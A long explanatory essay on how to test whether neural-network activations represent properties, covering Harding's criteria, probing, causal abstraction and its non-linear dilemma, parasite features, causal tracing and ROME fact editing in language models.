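Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes how a researcher could gather evidence about both the causes and the effects of a network's states. She uses three criteria for whether a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform some task, and the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Philosophers of cognitive science already accept similar criteria, and Harding proposes an experiment to test each one. She calls the criteria building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. A follower of Millikan and a follower of Block could run the same tests and still disagree about what the results mean.

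### A system, a property and a task

Harding cuts a network in two at the activations under study. The encoder is everything before the cut, and it turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$. The decoder is everything after the cut, and it turns that vector into the output $S(s)$:

$$s \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{encoder}\ }\; h(s) \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{decoder}\ }\; S(s) .$$

In a transformer, the researcher can make this cut at any layer. She then specifies a task $D$, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and a property $Z$, which is a set of labels such as "singular" and "plural". Each input has a correct label. When the network runs on every input in the task, it produces the pattern of activations

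$$h(D) = \{h(s) : s \in D\} .$$

On Harding's account, this whole pattern is the vehicle. A vector can't carry information by itself, just as we learn nothing from one reading of an unfamiliar gauge until we know how its readings vary.

Because researchers choose the task, they can run the tests without first settling whether a language model's states represent anything beyond text. Most of Harding's examples are properties of words and sentences, for which that question hardly arises. A teleosemanticist would want a task that training selected the network to perform. But people often use language models for tasks that nobody trained them on, and Harding wants her tests to apply there too.

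### Testing for information

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a classifier $g$ that takes an activation vector and returns a probability for each label. She then measures its cross-entropy loss $L(g)$, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. No probe that sees only the activations can have an expected loss below $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the activations. It follows that

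$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L(g) .$$

A probe's low loss therefore guarantees that the unit carries at least a certain amount of information. In the engineer's original data, the uncertainty about whether an input showed a cat was 0.72 bits. Suppose her probe gives a 90% probability of a cat whenever the cat unit fires and 5% whenever it doesn't. Its loss on those 1,000 inputs is about 0.33 bits, so the unit must carry at least the difference, about 0.4 bits. The unit actually carries 0.45 bits, and the probe's figure is lower because its probabilities are slightly off. A probe that always gave a 20% probability would have a loss of 0.72 bits and wouldn't guarantee any information, so one probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

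Harding counts the information criterion as met if some probe has a loss below a chosen threshold on inputs outside its training data. She argues that success on new inputs rules out coincidental correlations, but whether it does depends on where those inputs come from. If a photographer happened to put a sofa in every cat picture, a probe that detected sofas would also appear to detect cats in any of his pictures held out from training.

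### Testing for use

The use criterion concerns a counterfactual. If the researcher removed the information about a property and left everything else alone, would the output get worse? Harding calls such a change an *ablate* intervention. It is a function $a$ that replaces $h(s)$ with $a(h(s))$, and it has to reduce the information without disturbing anything else. For a single input, she measures information by how certain a probe is, so the intervention must satisfy

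$$H\bigl(g(a(h(s)))\bigr) > H\bigl(g(h(s))\bigr)$$

for every successful probe $g$ that could plausibly stand in for the network's own way of reading the property. She requires this of every such probe because nobody knows which one the decoder resembles. She also imposes a control condition, which is that probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. The same activations usually carry information about many things, and an intervention that damages several of them doesn't show which one the network was using.

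One of her examples involves BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher thinks that BERT uses the nouns' number (singular or plural) to choose the verb. The researcher removes the information about number, and the two verbs become about equally likely, as predicted. But if the intervention also scrambled BERT's information about the sentence's structure, BERT may have been unable to identify which noun was the subject, and the result would not support the claim about number.

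This can easily happen. Suppose that an activation vector has two entries. A probe for number reads the first entry, and a probe for tense adds 0.6 times the first entry to 0.8 times the second. Each probe turns its total $t$ into a probability of "singular" or "present" by the formula $1/(1+e^{-t})$. For $h = (2, 1)$, both totals are 2, so both probabilities are 88%. Setting the first entry to zero gives (0, 1), which lowers the number probe's probability to 50% but also lowers the tense probe's to 69%. Moving the vector to (0, 2.5) also lowers the number probe's probability to 50%, but leaves the tense probe's at 88%. Judged by these two probes, the move to (0, 2.5) is an *ablate* intervention, and setting only the first entry to zero is not.

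Iterative null space projection, an existing method for erasing a property, resembles setting the entry to zero. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that it can disturb other properties that overlap with the erased one. It also does more than her definition requires, since an *ablate* intervention only has to make the probes less certain. She suggests moving the activation in small steps that change one probe's predictions, with a penalty for changing the predictions of the others.

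The output must also get worse in the way we would expect from losing that particular property. Harding takes an example from an anonymous referee, in which a model has to continue "the man with the children". Before the intervention, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about grammatical number and the intervention removes that information, both probabilities should move to 50%. Suppose the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were". The output is worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural as sharply as before. Its uncertainty about number is still 0.08 bits, whereas an even choice between "is" and "are" would make it 1 bit. The drop in the probability of "is" is a poor guide here, because "is" loses nearly all its probability when the model switches to "was" and only about half when the model loses the information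 about number.

Harding treats an unexpected change like this as a sign that the intervention failed the control condition and altered something else, here presumably tense. A researcher can look for such failures with inputs where the property shouldn't matter. For instance, the verb has the same form after "the man can" as after "the men can", so removing information about number should make no difference.

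Researchers can't check every other property, so they work from a list. Harding recommends making the list long, since extra probes require few resources, and comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size. Even so, some properties may be impossible to separate. If the engineer changes only the cat unit, a value that makes one probe less sure of "cat" will probably make another less sure of "cat or fox". Harding accepts that when researchers can't alter the information about one property without altering the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Her tests can therefore reduce the number of candidate contents, but they won't always leave just one.

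A negative result is also hard to interpret. Yetman compares it to a house that burns down because a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same time, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Neural networks often have this sort of redundancy, so a researcher who removes information from one place and sees no change may need to remove it from several places at once.

### Testing for error

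Suppose BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she changes the activations so that the outputs of part-of-speech probes move towards "noun", and leaves other properties unchanged. Harding calls this a *correct* intervention. If BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

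In general, a *correct* intervention moves the probes' predictions closer to the true distribution of labels, $p_Z(s)$. Harding measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they come apart:

$$D_{KL}\bigl(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\bigr) < D_{KL}\bigl(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(h(s))\bigr) .$$

When the cat unit fires for a fox at dusk, a well-calibrated probe gives "cat" a probability of 76%. The true label is "not a cat", so the divergence is $-\log_2 0.24$, or 2.1 bits. If the engineer changes the activation until the probe gives "cat" only 10%, the divergence falls to 0.15 bits. If the network then answers "fox", the original activation had misrepresented the fox as a cat. For the property "cat or fox", the true label is "yes" and the probe gives it 100%, so there is no error to correct.

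The engineer therefore has to choose a candidate content before she can test for errors. The task can give her a reason to prefer one candidate. Correcting the activation to match whether a cat is present improves the output if the task is to name the animal, but makes it worse if the task is to let any small animal through the flap. Whether the network has made a mistake thus depends partly on which task she chose, and she needs a further theory, such as Millikan's or Shea's, to decide which task is the right one.

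### Yetman's four conditions

On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions, which don't include error, are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether any of them is necessary. The second condition distinguishes having information from being able to act on it. Someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk would have the information but couldn't navigate by it.

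Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman imagines Maha, who drives to her children's school from a new starting point. She may have a map, or she may just be in the habit of taking every right turn, which happens to lead to the school. If roadworks close one of those turnings, the habit will fail, but a map would show her another way. She could also get there by trying every street, so Yetman thinks we can never tell from behaviour alone whether someone has a representation. For neural networks, he turns to the same tools as Harding, using probes to test for information and exploitability and interventions to test behaviour and role.

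The two accounts differ over whether representation is relative to a task. Harding holds that it is, and Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two points in the city. The objection matters for a unit labelled "deception", because a safety team will want to know that it represents deception in conversations unlike the ones they tested. But Yetman concedes that judgements of robustness themselves depend on the task and the environment. A researcher who follows him must still specify a range of behaviour, and she could choose a task $D$ for Harding's account that covers the same range. The dispute therefore affects how widely she may state her conclusion more than it affects her experiments.

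They also disagree about error. Yetman argues that an accurate representation can reliably lead to failure, as when a walker lines up the compass on her map back to front. An inaccurate one can lead to success, as when a driver whose map is right only about the highways stays on them. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and that we don't need it as a criterion.

These examples count against Harding's test more than against her criterion. The driver's map is wrong about the side streets, so it can misrepresent, which is all the criterion requires. The test would miss this error because correcting the side streets wouldn't improve his driving. It would also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 2 degrees too low, and someone has also set the target 2 degrees too low. Correcting only the sensor would make the room too cold. Harding allows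 for such cases when she says that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The criterion still seems worth keeping, because the engineer wanted to know when her network had made a mistake, and a content that the network could never get wrong wouldn't help her.

### Which decoders count

All of Harding's tests depend on which probes may stand in for the network's own decoder, and she suggests two constraints on them. The linearity constraint allows a probe only to multiply the entries of the activation vector by fixed weights, add them up and turn the totals into probabilities. The size constraint excludes a probe if a smaller one from the same family does at least as well. She regards both as provisional and treats the full list of admissible probes as an open problem.

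The information criterion would be too easy to meet without constraints. Activations can't add information about the input, but they preserve nearly all of it, so a powerful enough probe can work out almost any property that the input reveals. The researcher would then learn more about the probe than about the network. Some researchers guard against this by checking whether the same kind of probe can learn arbitrary labels. Yetman compares a small probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but if the child gets stuck, the adult may still succeed.

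The use criterion, by contrast, would be almost impossible to meet if every function were admissible as a probe. An *ablate* intervention has to make every admissible probe less certain. But a probe's success depends only on how it handles the activations that the network normally produces, so it can give any output for other activations. For almost any altered activation, some successful probe would still give a confident answer, so the researcher could almost never show that she had removed the information.

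The linearity constraint avoids both problems, but it may exclude the decoder that the network has. Suppose two entries of a vector are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the input shows a cat exactly when the entries match. A linear probe would minimize its loss by answering 50% every time, so it would find no information about cats. A small network with one hidden layer could read the property perfectly, and so could the next MLP in a transformer. Erasure has the same limitation, since Harding reports that a non-linear probe can still recover the property after iterative null space projection.

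### Causal abstraction and the non-linear dilemma

Causal abstraction may seem to avoid the choice of a probe. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but take the carry from 18 + 11, it returns 81 instead of 91. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that she thinks hold the carry, and checks whether the network also returns 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

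The carry may not have a neuron of its own. The researcher therefore needs an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that expresses the activation vector in new coordinates. She swaps one or more of these coordinates and then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the network's original coordinates. Distributed alignment search, devised by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns the map by gradient descent. It normally allows only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

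*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, we can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would lead to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

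Under these assumptions, the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Since every input has its own activations, the map can use them to identify the input. Since each output has some activation that leads to it, the map can send every swapped vector to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map would then work like a look-up table, and its success would be no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

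The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find one. In one experiment, a small three-layer network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, agreement with an algorithm that compares the items in each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network was untrained, with random weights, the most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80%. Agreement with another algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for that algorithm.

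Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialized models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. For the largest model, a map with eight layers was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's performance much more closely.

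Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss whatever the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, they can find whichever algorithm they look for. Based on their results with linear maps, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the largest Pythia model encodes the order of the names linearly, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

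One response is to test whether a map works on new material. The non-linear maps did badly when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. A map that captured a general variable for the order of the names should have worked on new names too, so this test offers some protection. A researcher can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

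*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues 2026) lists Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) among a growing number of writers who want interpretability results to be robust and general. But its experiments show that a linear map can pass on held-out data and still be misleading. Suppose one entry of a vector is −3 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 3 when it is feminine, and no later part of the model uses this entry. A second entry makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. The vector for "man" is (−3, −1) and the vector for "woman" is (3, −1). A rotation can pick out the diagonal direction (1, 1). If the researcher gives "man" the value that "woman" has along this diagonal, the vector moves to (0, 2), and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the form of the verb, although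 it never does.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found one that linked gender to the number of the verb in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found another for the carry in two-digit addition, which an earlier benchmark had proposed as a plausible variable. Deleting the two dimensions the map used for the carry lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. They take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add, but caution that models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

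Harding's conditions would rule out the parasite in the two-entry example. The swap changes the output of a probe for verb number from singular to plural, so it fails the control condition. Removing the information about gender wouldn't change the choice of verb, so the use criterion isn't met either.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) argued that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that no later part of the model uses. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore base their argument on the absence of any causal relation between the two directions that the map joins. This absence is harder to establish in a large model than in an example with two entries.

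### A score sheet

Causal tracing, probing and sparse autoencoders each provide some of the evidence needed for the three criteria. The table gives the conditions for marking each criterion as tested directly, indirectly or not at all. These three categories are this article's own, since Harding treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree. The marks reflect what researchers ordinarily do with each method. A test of information or use counts as direct only if there is also some justified limit on the probes or alignment maps.

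| Criterion | Directly | Indirectly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Researchers predict the property from the activations on new inputs and measure the error | The results would be surprising unless the activations carried the information, but nobody measures it | Nobody compares the activations with the property |
| Use | Researchers change the information about the property, check that other properties stay the same, and find the expected change in the output | Researchers change the activations and the output changes, but they don't check other properties | Nobody changes the activations |
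| Misrepresentation | Researchers take inputs that the model gets wrong, move the activations towards the true label, and see whether the output improves | Researchers find that the activations indicate the wrong label when the model makes a mistake, but they don't correct them | Nobody examines the model's mistakes |

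## Causal tracing

Most language models continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a way to find out which activations a model depends on for an answer like this. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and used the results to choose where to change a model's weights so that the model would place a landmark in another city.

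### Three runs of one prompt

The researcher runs the model on the same prompt three times. On the clean run, she records every activation. On the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Eiffel Tower") before they enter the first layer. Later layers receive little information about which building the text names, and "Paris" becomes less likely. On the third run, she adds the same noise but restores the activation from the clean run at one layer and one token position. If "Paris" becomes likely again, the restored activation matters for the answer.

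Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ be the probabilities of "Paris" on the clean run, on the corrupted run and on the run that restores the activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,h} - P_* .$$

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 on the clean run, 0.05 on the corrupted run and 0.60 after the researcher restores one activation. The total effect is 0.85 and the indirect effect is 0.55, so restoring this activation alone recovers about 65% of the probability lost to the noise. She repeats the third run for every layer and token position to map where restoring an activation raises the probability of "Paris".

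Meng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% on the clean runs and 8.5% on the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations helped most in two places. One was the last few layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Tower" in our example. Restoring the layer 15 activation at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

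Meng and colleagues then measured what the attention and MLP components contributed. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Restoring an early activation had much less effect when they held the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs, which suggests that the activation helps mainly through those MLPs. They proposed that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers carries the relevant ones to the end of the prompt.

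They found a similar pattern in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the layers with the largest effects differed. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on 100 prompts in a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP had the larger effect.

Individual prompts differ from the average. In the prompt about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the activations at "Mitsubishi" mattered and those at "Electric" hardly did. In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the important word seemed to be "Madame". Someone who answered from the title alone would be guessing that a woman with a French title died in France, and we wouldn't say they knew where she died. So a large indirect effect can come from a good guess as well as from a stored fact.

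### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats part of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key is a vector $k$ that the MLP computes from its input, the value is its output $v$, and a matrix of weights $W$ turns one into the other, so that $Wk = v$. To move the tower to Rome, an engineer first runs the model on several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the keys at the last token, which gives $k_*$. She then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model continue the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, she changes the weights to

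$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*} ,$$

where $C$ summarizes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is "rank-one" because it consists of one column vector multiplied by one row vector.

An example with two-entry keys shows how far such an edit spreads. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, so it drops out, and let $k_*$ be (1, 0). A subject whose key is (0, 1) gets the same value as before, because its key is orthogonal to $k_*$. A subject whose key is (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change, whether or not the engineer meant to change that subject.

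Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements they compiled. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one. On 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded for essentially all of the prompts used to make them and for 96.4% of paraphrases. They also checked similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other sights in Paris after an edit about the Eiffel Tower. The true answer was more probable for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on 87.9% of paraphrases, but the true answer was more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on similar subjects.

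Some edited models produced text that went well beyond the sentence the engineer changed. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe a version of GPT-J edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It gives directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, and it suggests Roman sights when asked what is nearby. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. The edit didn't mention Loch Lomond, so the model must have combined the new location with what it had already learned about Scotland.

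### How tracing scores

Chalmers says that causal tracing relies "almost wholly on use rather than information". An activation counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because of its effect on the output, and nobody measures what it correlates with. This is true of how activations are scored, but the procedure also depends on where the restored activation comes from. Researchers take it from a run in which the text named the Eiffel Tower, and restore it in a run where noise has removed most other traces of that name. If the activation were the same for every subject, restoring it could hardly bring back "Paris" for one prompt and "Seattle" for another. The results therefore suggest that the activation carries information about the subject, so tracing tests the information criterion indirectly.

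This is information about which subject the text names. It is harder to say how the activation could carry the information that the tower is in Paris, because that fact, like 2 + 2 = 4, doesn't vary from one input to the next. The engineer needs a property that varies, such as the city where the named building stands. She could then check whether activations for many buildings predict their cities, but that would be probing, which tracing doesn't require.

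Tracing also tests the use criterion only indirectly. It restores a whole activation vector, with everything the vector carries about the subject, so it doesn't show which property made the difference. It also puts information back, whereas Harding's *ablate* intervention removes it. An activation could help a damaged run without being needed on an ordinary one, if other parts of the model hold the same information.

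The experiment doesn't test misrepresentation, because GPT-2 XL answered all 1,000 prompts correctly. The same procedure would work on a wrong answer. A researcher could trace a model's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia by recording the probability of "Sydney", but she would need another source to establish that the answer is wrong. As Chalmers notes, she must also choose each fact before tracing it, so the method won't find a belief that nobody thought to look for.

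### The fact or the word

Tracing measures the probability of one word. An activation that represented the tower's location would raise the probability of "Paris", but so would an activation that only promoted the word. For the activations at the end of the prompt, the results give us little reason to think that they represent the location rather than just promote the word.

The activation at "Tower", by contrast, is the same whether the prompt continues "is in" or "was completed in", because each token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens. It therefore can't be a simple disposition to produce "Paris" next. At most, it disposes the model to produce "Paris" if the rest of the prompt calls for a location. But for the same reason, it can't represent only that the tower is in Paris. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, points out that the model has to retrieve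 many facts about the tower before it reaches the words that determine which one is needed. Tracing the year of completion would probably lead to the same token, and the restored vector would be just as good a candidate for representing that the tower was completed in 1889.

One way to narrow this down is to restore the activation for a different subject. Suppose a researcher corrupts the Eiffel Tower prompt and puts in the clean activation for the Louvre. If "Paris" returned just as strongly, the effect would come from something the two buildings share, such as being in Paris or being a French landmark.

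Meng and colleagues respond that knowing a fact differs from being able to recite it, because a change in knowledge carries over to other wordings and doesn't affect unrelated facts. To support this, they edited the attention components near the end of GPT-2 XL instead of its middle MLPs. The model then gave the new answer fairly often to the original prompt but failed on paraphrases. The comparison is good evidence that the middle layers do more than make a word more likely. It doesn't show how much more, because a paraphrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is situated in" still contains the tower's name and still has "Rome" as the new answer.

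Thibodeau tried prompts that left out the edited subject's name, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt that began with Rome and asked for its landmark produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. He also edited a model to make English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. The model gave English when the prompt contained her name and French when the prompt described her by a film she had been in. We can't tell from these individual examples how often such failures occur, but we would expect anyone who accepted the new facts to answer these prompts in line with them.

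An edit's "ripple effects" are the further changes it should cause. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in only one direction, so making the Eiffel Tower the answer to a question about Rome requires a second edit. This may be a limitation of the model more than of the method, since Berglund and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern, the "reversal curse", after ordinary training. If GPT-2 XL also stored the original fact in only one direction, the activation at "Tower" never had the full role of a belief that the tower is in Paris.

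How other edits spread depended on the words used. Thibodeau edited GPT-2 so that cheese came from cow dung instead of milk. The edit didn't affect "fromage", the French word for cheese. It sometimes changed "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", and it made "milk" less likely for all the cheeses he measured. The two-entry example suggests why, since an edit affects another subject to the extent that its key overlaps with the edited subject's key. The keys for "cheddar" and "cheese" may overlap more than those for "fromage" and "cheese", even though "fromage" and "cheese" mean the same thing.

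He also mentions a model that had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome". This looks much more like a tendency to produce a word than a belief about a museum. By contrast, a tendency to produce "Scotland" wouldn't explain "Loch Lomond", because the edit hadn't made that word more likely. The edited activations seem to act both as beliefs about a subject and as tendencies to produce a word, to different degrees in different edits.

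### Whether tracing finds where to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, we would expect edits to work best there. Meng and colleagues found that on average they do, with edits to GPT-2 XL generalizing best in the middle layers at the last subject token. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each at nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.81 out of 0.90, or 0.9.

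At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%. Edits are usually made in layers 4 to 9, and they also worked for many facts that seemed to be stored in other layers.

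The edits may have been too easy. They scored over 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and a method that spreads the change over several layers, and they tested other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2%.

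Hase and colleagues conclude that where activations carry factual information, which tracing measures, is a separate question from where an edit will change the output. A model adds information to the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute.

The idea behind ROME also weakens the evidence from a successful edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a language model that isn't a transformer, explains that any linear transformation can act as a key-value store. If an engineer can write a new association into almost any matrix, a successful edit doesn't show that the matrix held the old one.

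A failed edit can also mislead. Some ROME edits made a model collapse immediately, which could have suggested that certain facts were too deeply embedded to change. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the collapses to irregularities in the ROME code and found that a corrected version no longer caused them.

Some later studies use ROME without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses it to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B at the editing software's default layer. That is reasonable given Hase and colleagues' results, but a successful edit in such a study provides no evidence about tracing. Both models are also old and small. Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models larger than GPT-J, and most frontier models today are far larger.

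### Patching part of a vector

A whole activation vector carries many facts about the tower, so a researcher may want to patch only the part that concerns the tower's location. They can do this by choosing a direction and replacing only the activation's component along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argues that this can create an illusion.

The illusion arises much as the parasite feature that seemed to link gender to the form of a verb did, but here the entry that later layers use can be inactive on ordinary prompts. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 for buildings in Paris and −1 for buildings in Rome, but later layers don't use it. A positive second entry would lead the model to answer "Paris", but on ordinary prompts that entry is always 0, and the model gets its answer from somewhere else. A researcher changes the Colosseum's vector, (−1,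 0), so that its component along the diagonal (1, 1) matches that of the Eiffel Tower's vector, (1, 0). The Colosseum's vector becomes (0, 1), the model places the Colosseum in Paris, and the researcher seems to have found the direction that represents the city.

Patching the whole vector would have avoided this mistake. The Colosseum's vector would have become (1, 0), leaving the second entry at 0 and the answer unchanged. A whole-vector patch is therefore less open to this illusion, but it can't isolate one property. A patch along one direction might do so, but it can also produce an effect that the model doesn't normally have. ROME may have a similar problem, because gradient descent may find a $v_*$ that leads to "Rome" through directions the model hardly uses.

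Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions on this definition. They also argue that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Their first objection seems right as a warning against rejecting every direction that has an unused part, but the example still shows that a change in the output isn't enough. The researcher should also check that the part later layers use varies with the city on ordinary prompts, which it doesn't in this example.

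Even a direction that passes this check may not be specific to one property. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a standard measure for interchange experiments assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. If the activations for "in Paris" and "French" overlap, replacing one set will partly replace the other.

### What the edited model represents

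An edited model is a useful test for theories of content because we know exactly what the engineer changed. If an engineer edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, what the activation at "Tower" now represents depends largely on $v_*$, the vector used for the edit. This vector may resemble those the model already produces for the Colosseum and the Pantheon, or it may be unlike them and just happen to make the model output "Rome".

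On Dretske's definition, the activation can't carry the information that the tower is in Rome, because the tower isn't there. But his account of learning allows a state to keep the content it acquired in training. If the vector is of the familiar kind, and that kind came to indicate buildings in Rome, then the edited model misrepresents the tower as being in Rome, the same sort of mistake as the child made in calling an aeroplane a bird. If the vector is unfamiliar, it never indicated anything during training. It now occurs when the text names the Eiffel Tower, so a theory based on current correlations would take it to represent the tower, or perhaps just the name, with no content about Rome.

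Teleosemantic theories also give different answers in the two cases. Training selected the later layers for using activations like the Colosseum's to answer questions about location. On Millikan's theory, a familiar vector therefore represents that the tower is in Rome, since that would have to be true for those layers to perform their function properly. An unfamiliar vector's only history is a search of at most 20 steps of gradient descent, which mainly rewarded the word "Rome". If that search counts as selection, and the most recent selection matters most, then the vector's function is to produce "Rome" and the model's answer is a success. A better teleosemantic account is that the search was part of the engineer's design and that the vector has not yet persisted because of anything it does.

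An edit may leave a trace of its history in a model's weights, unlike the random process that generates a copy of a trained model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the change, and the edited relation, such as a building's location, from the edited weights. An engineer might therefore be able to tell an edited falsehood from one the model learned from its training text, even if both lead to the same answers.

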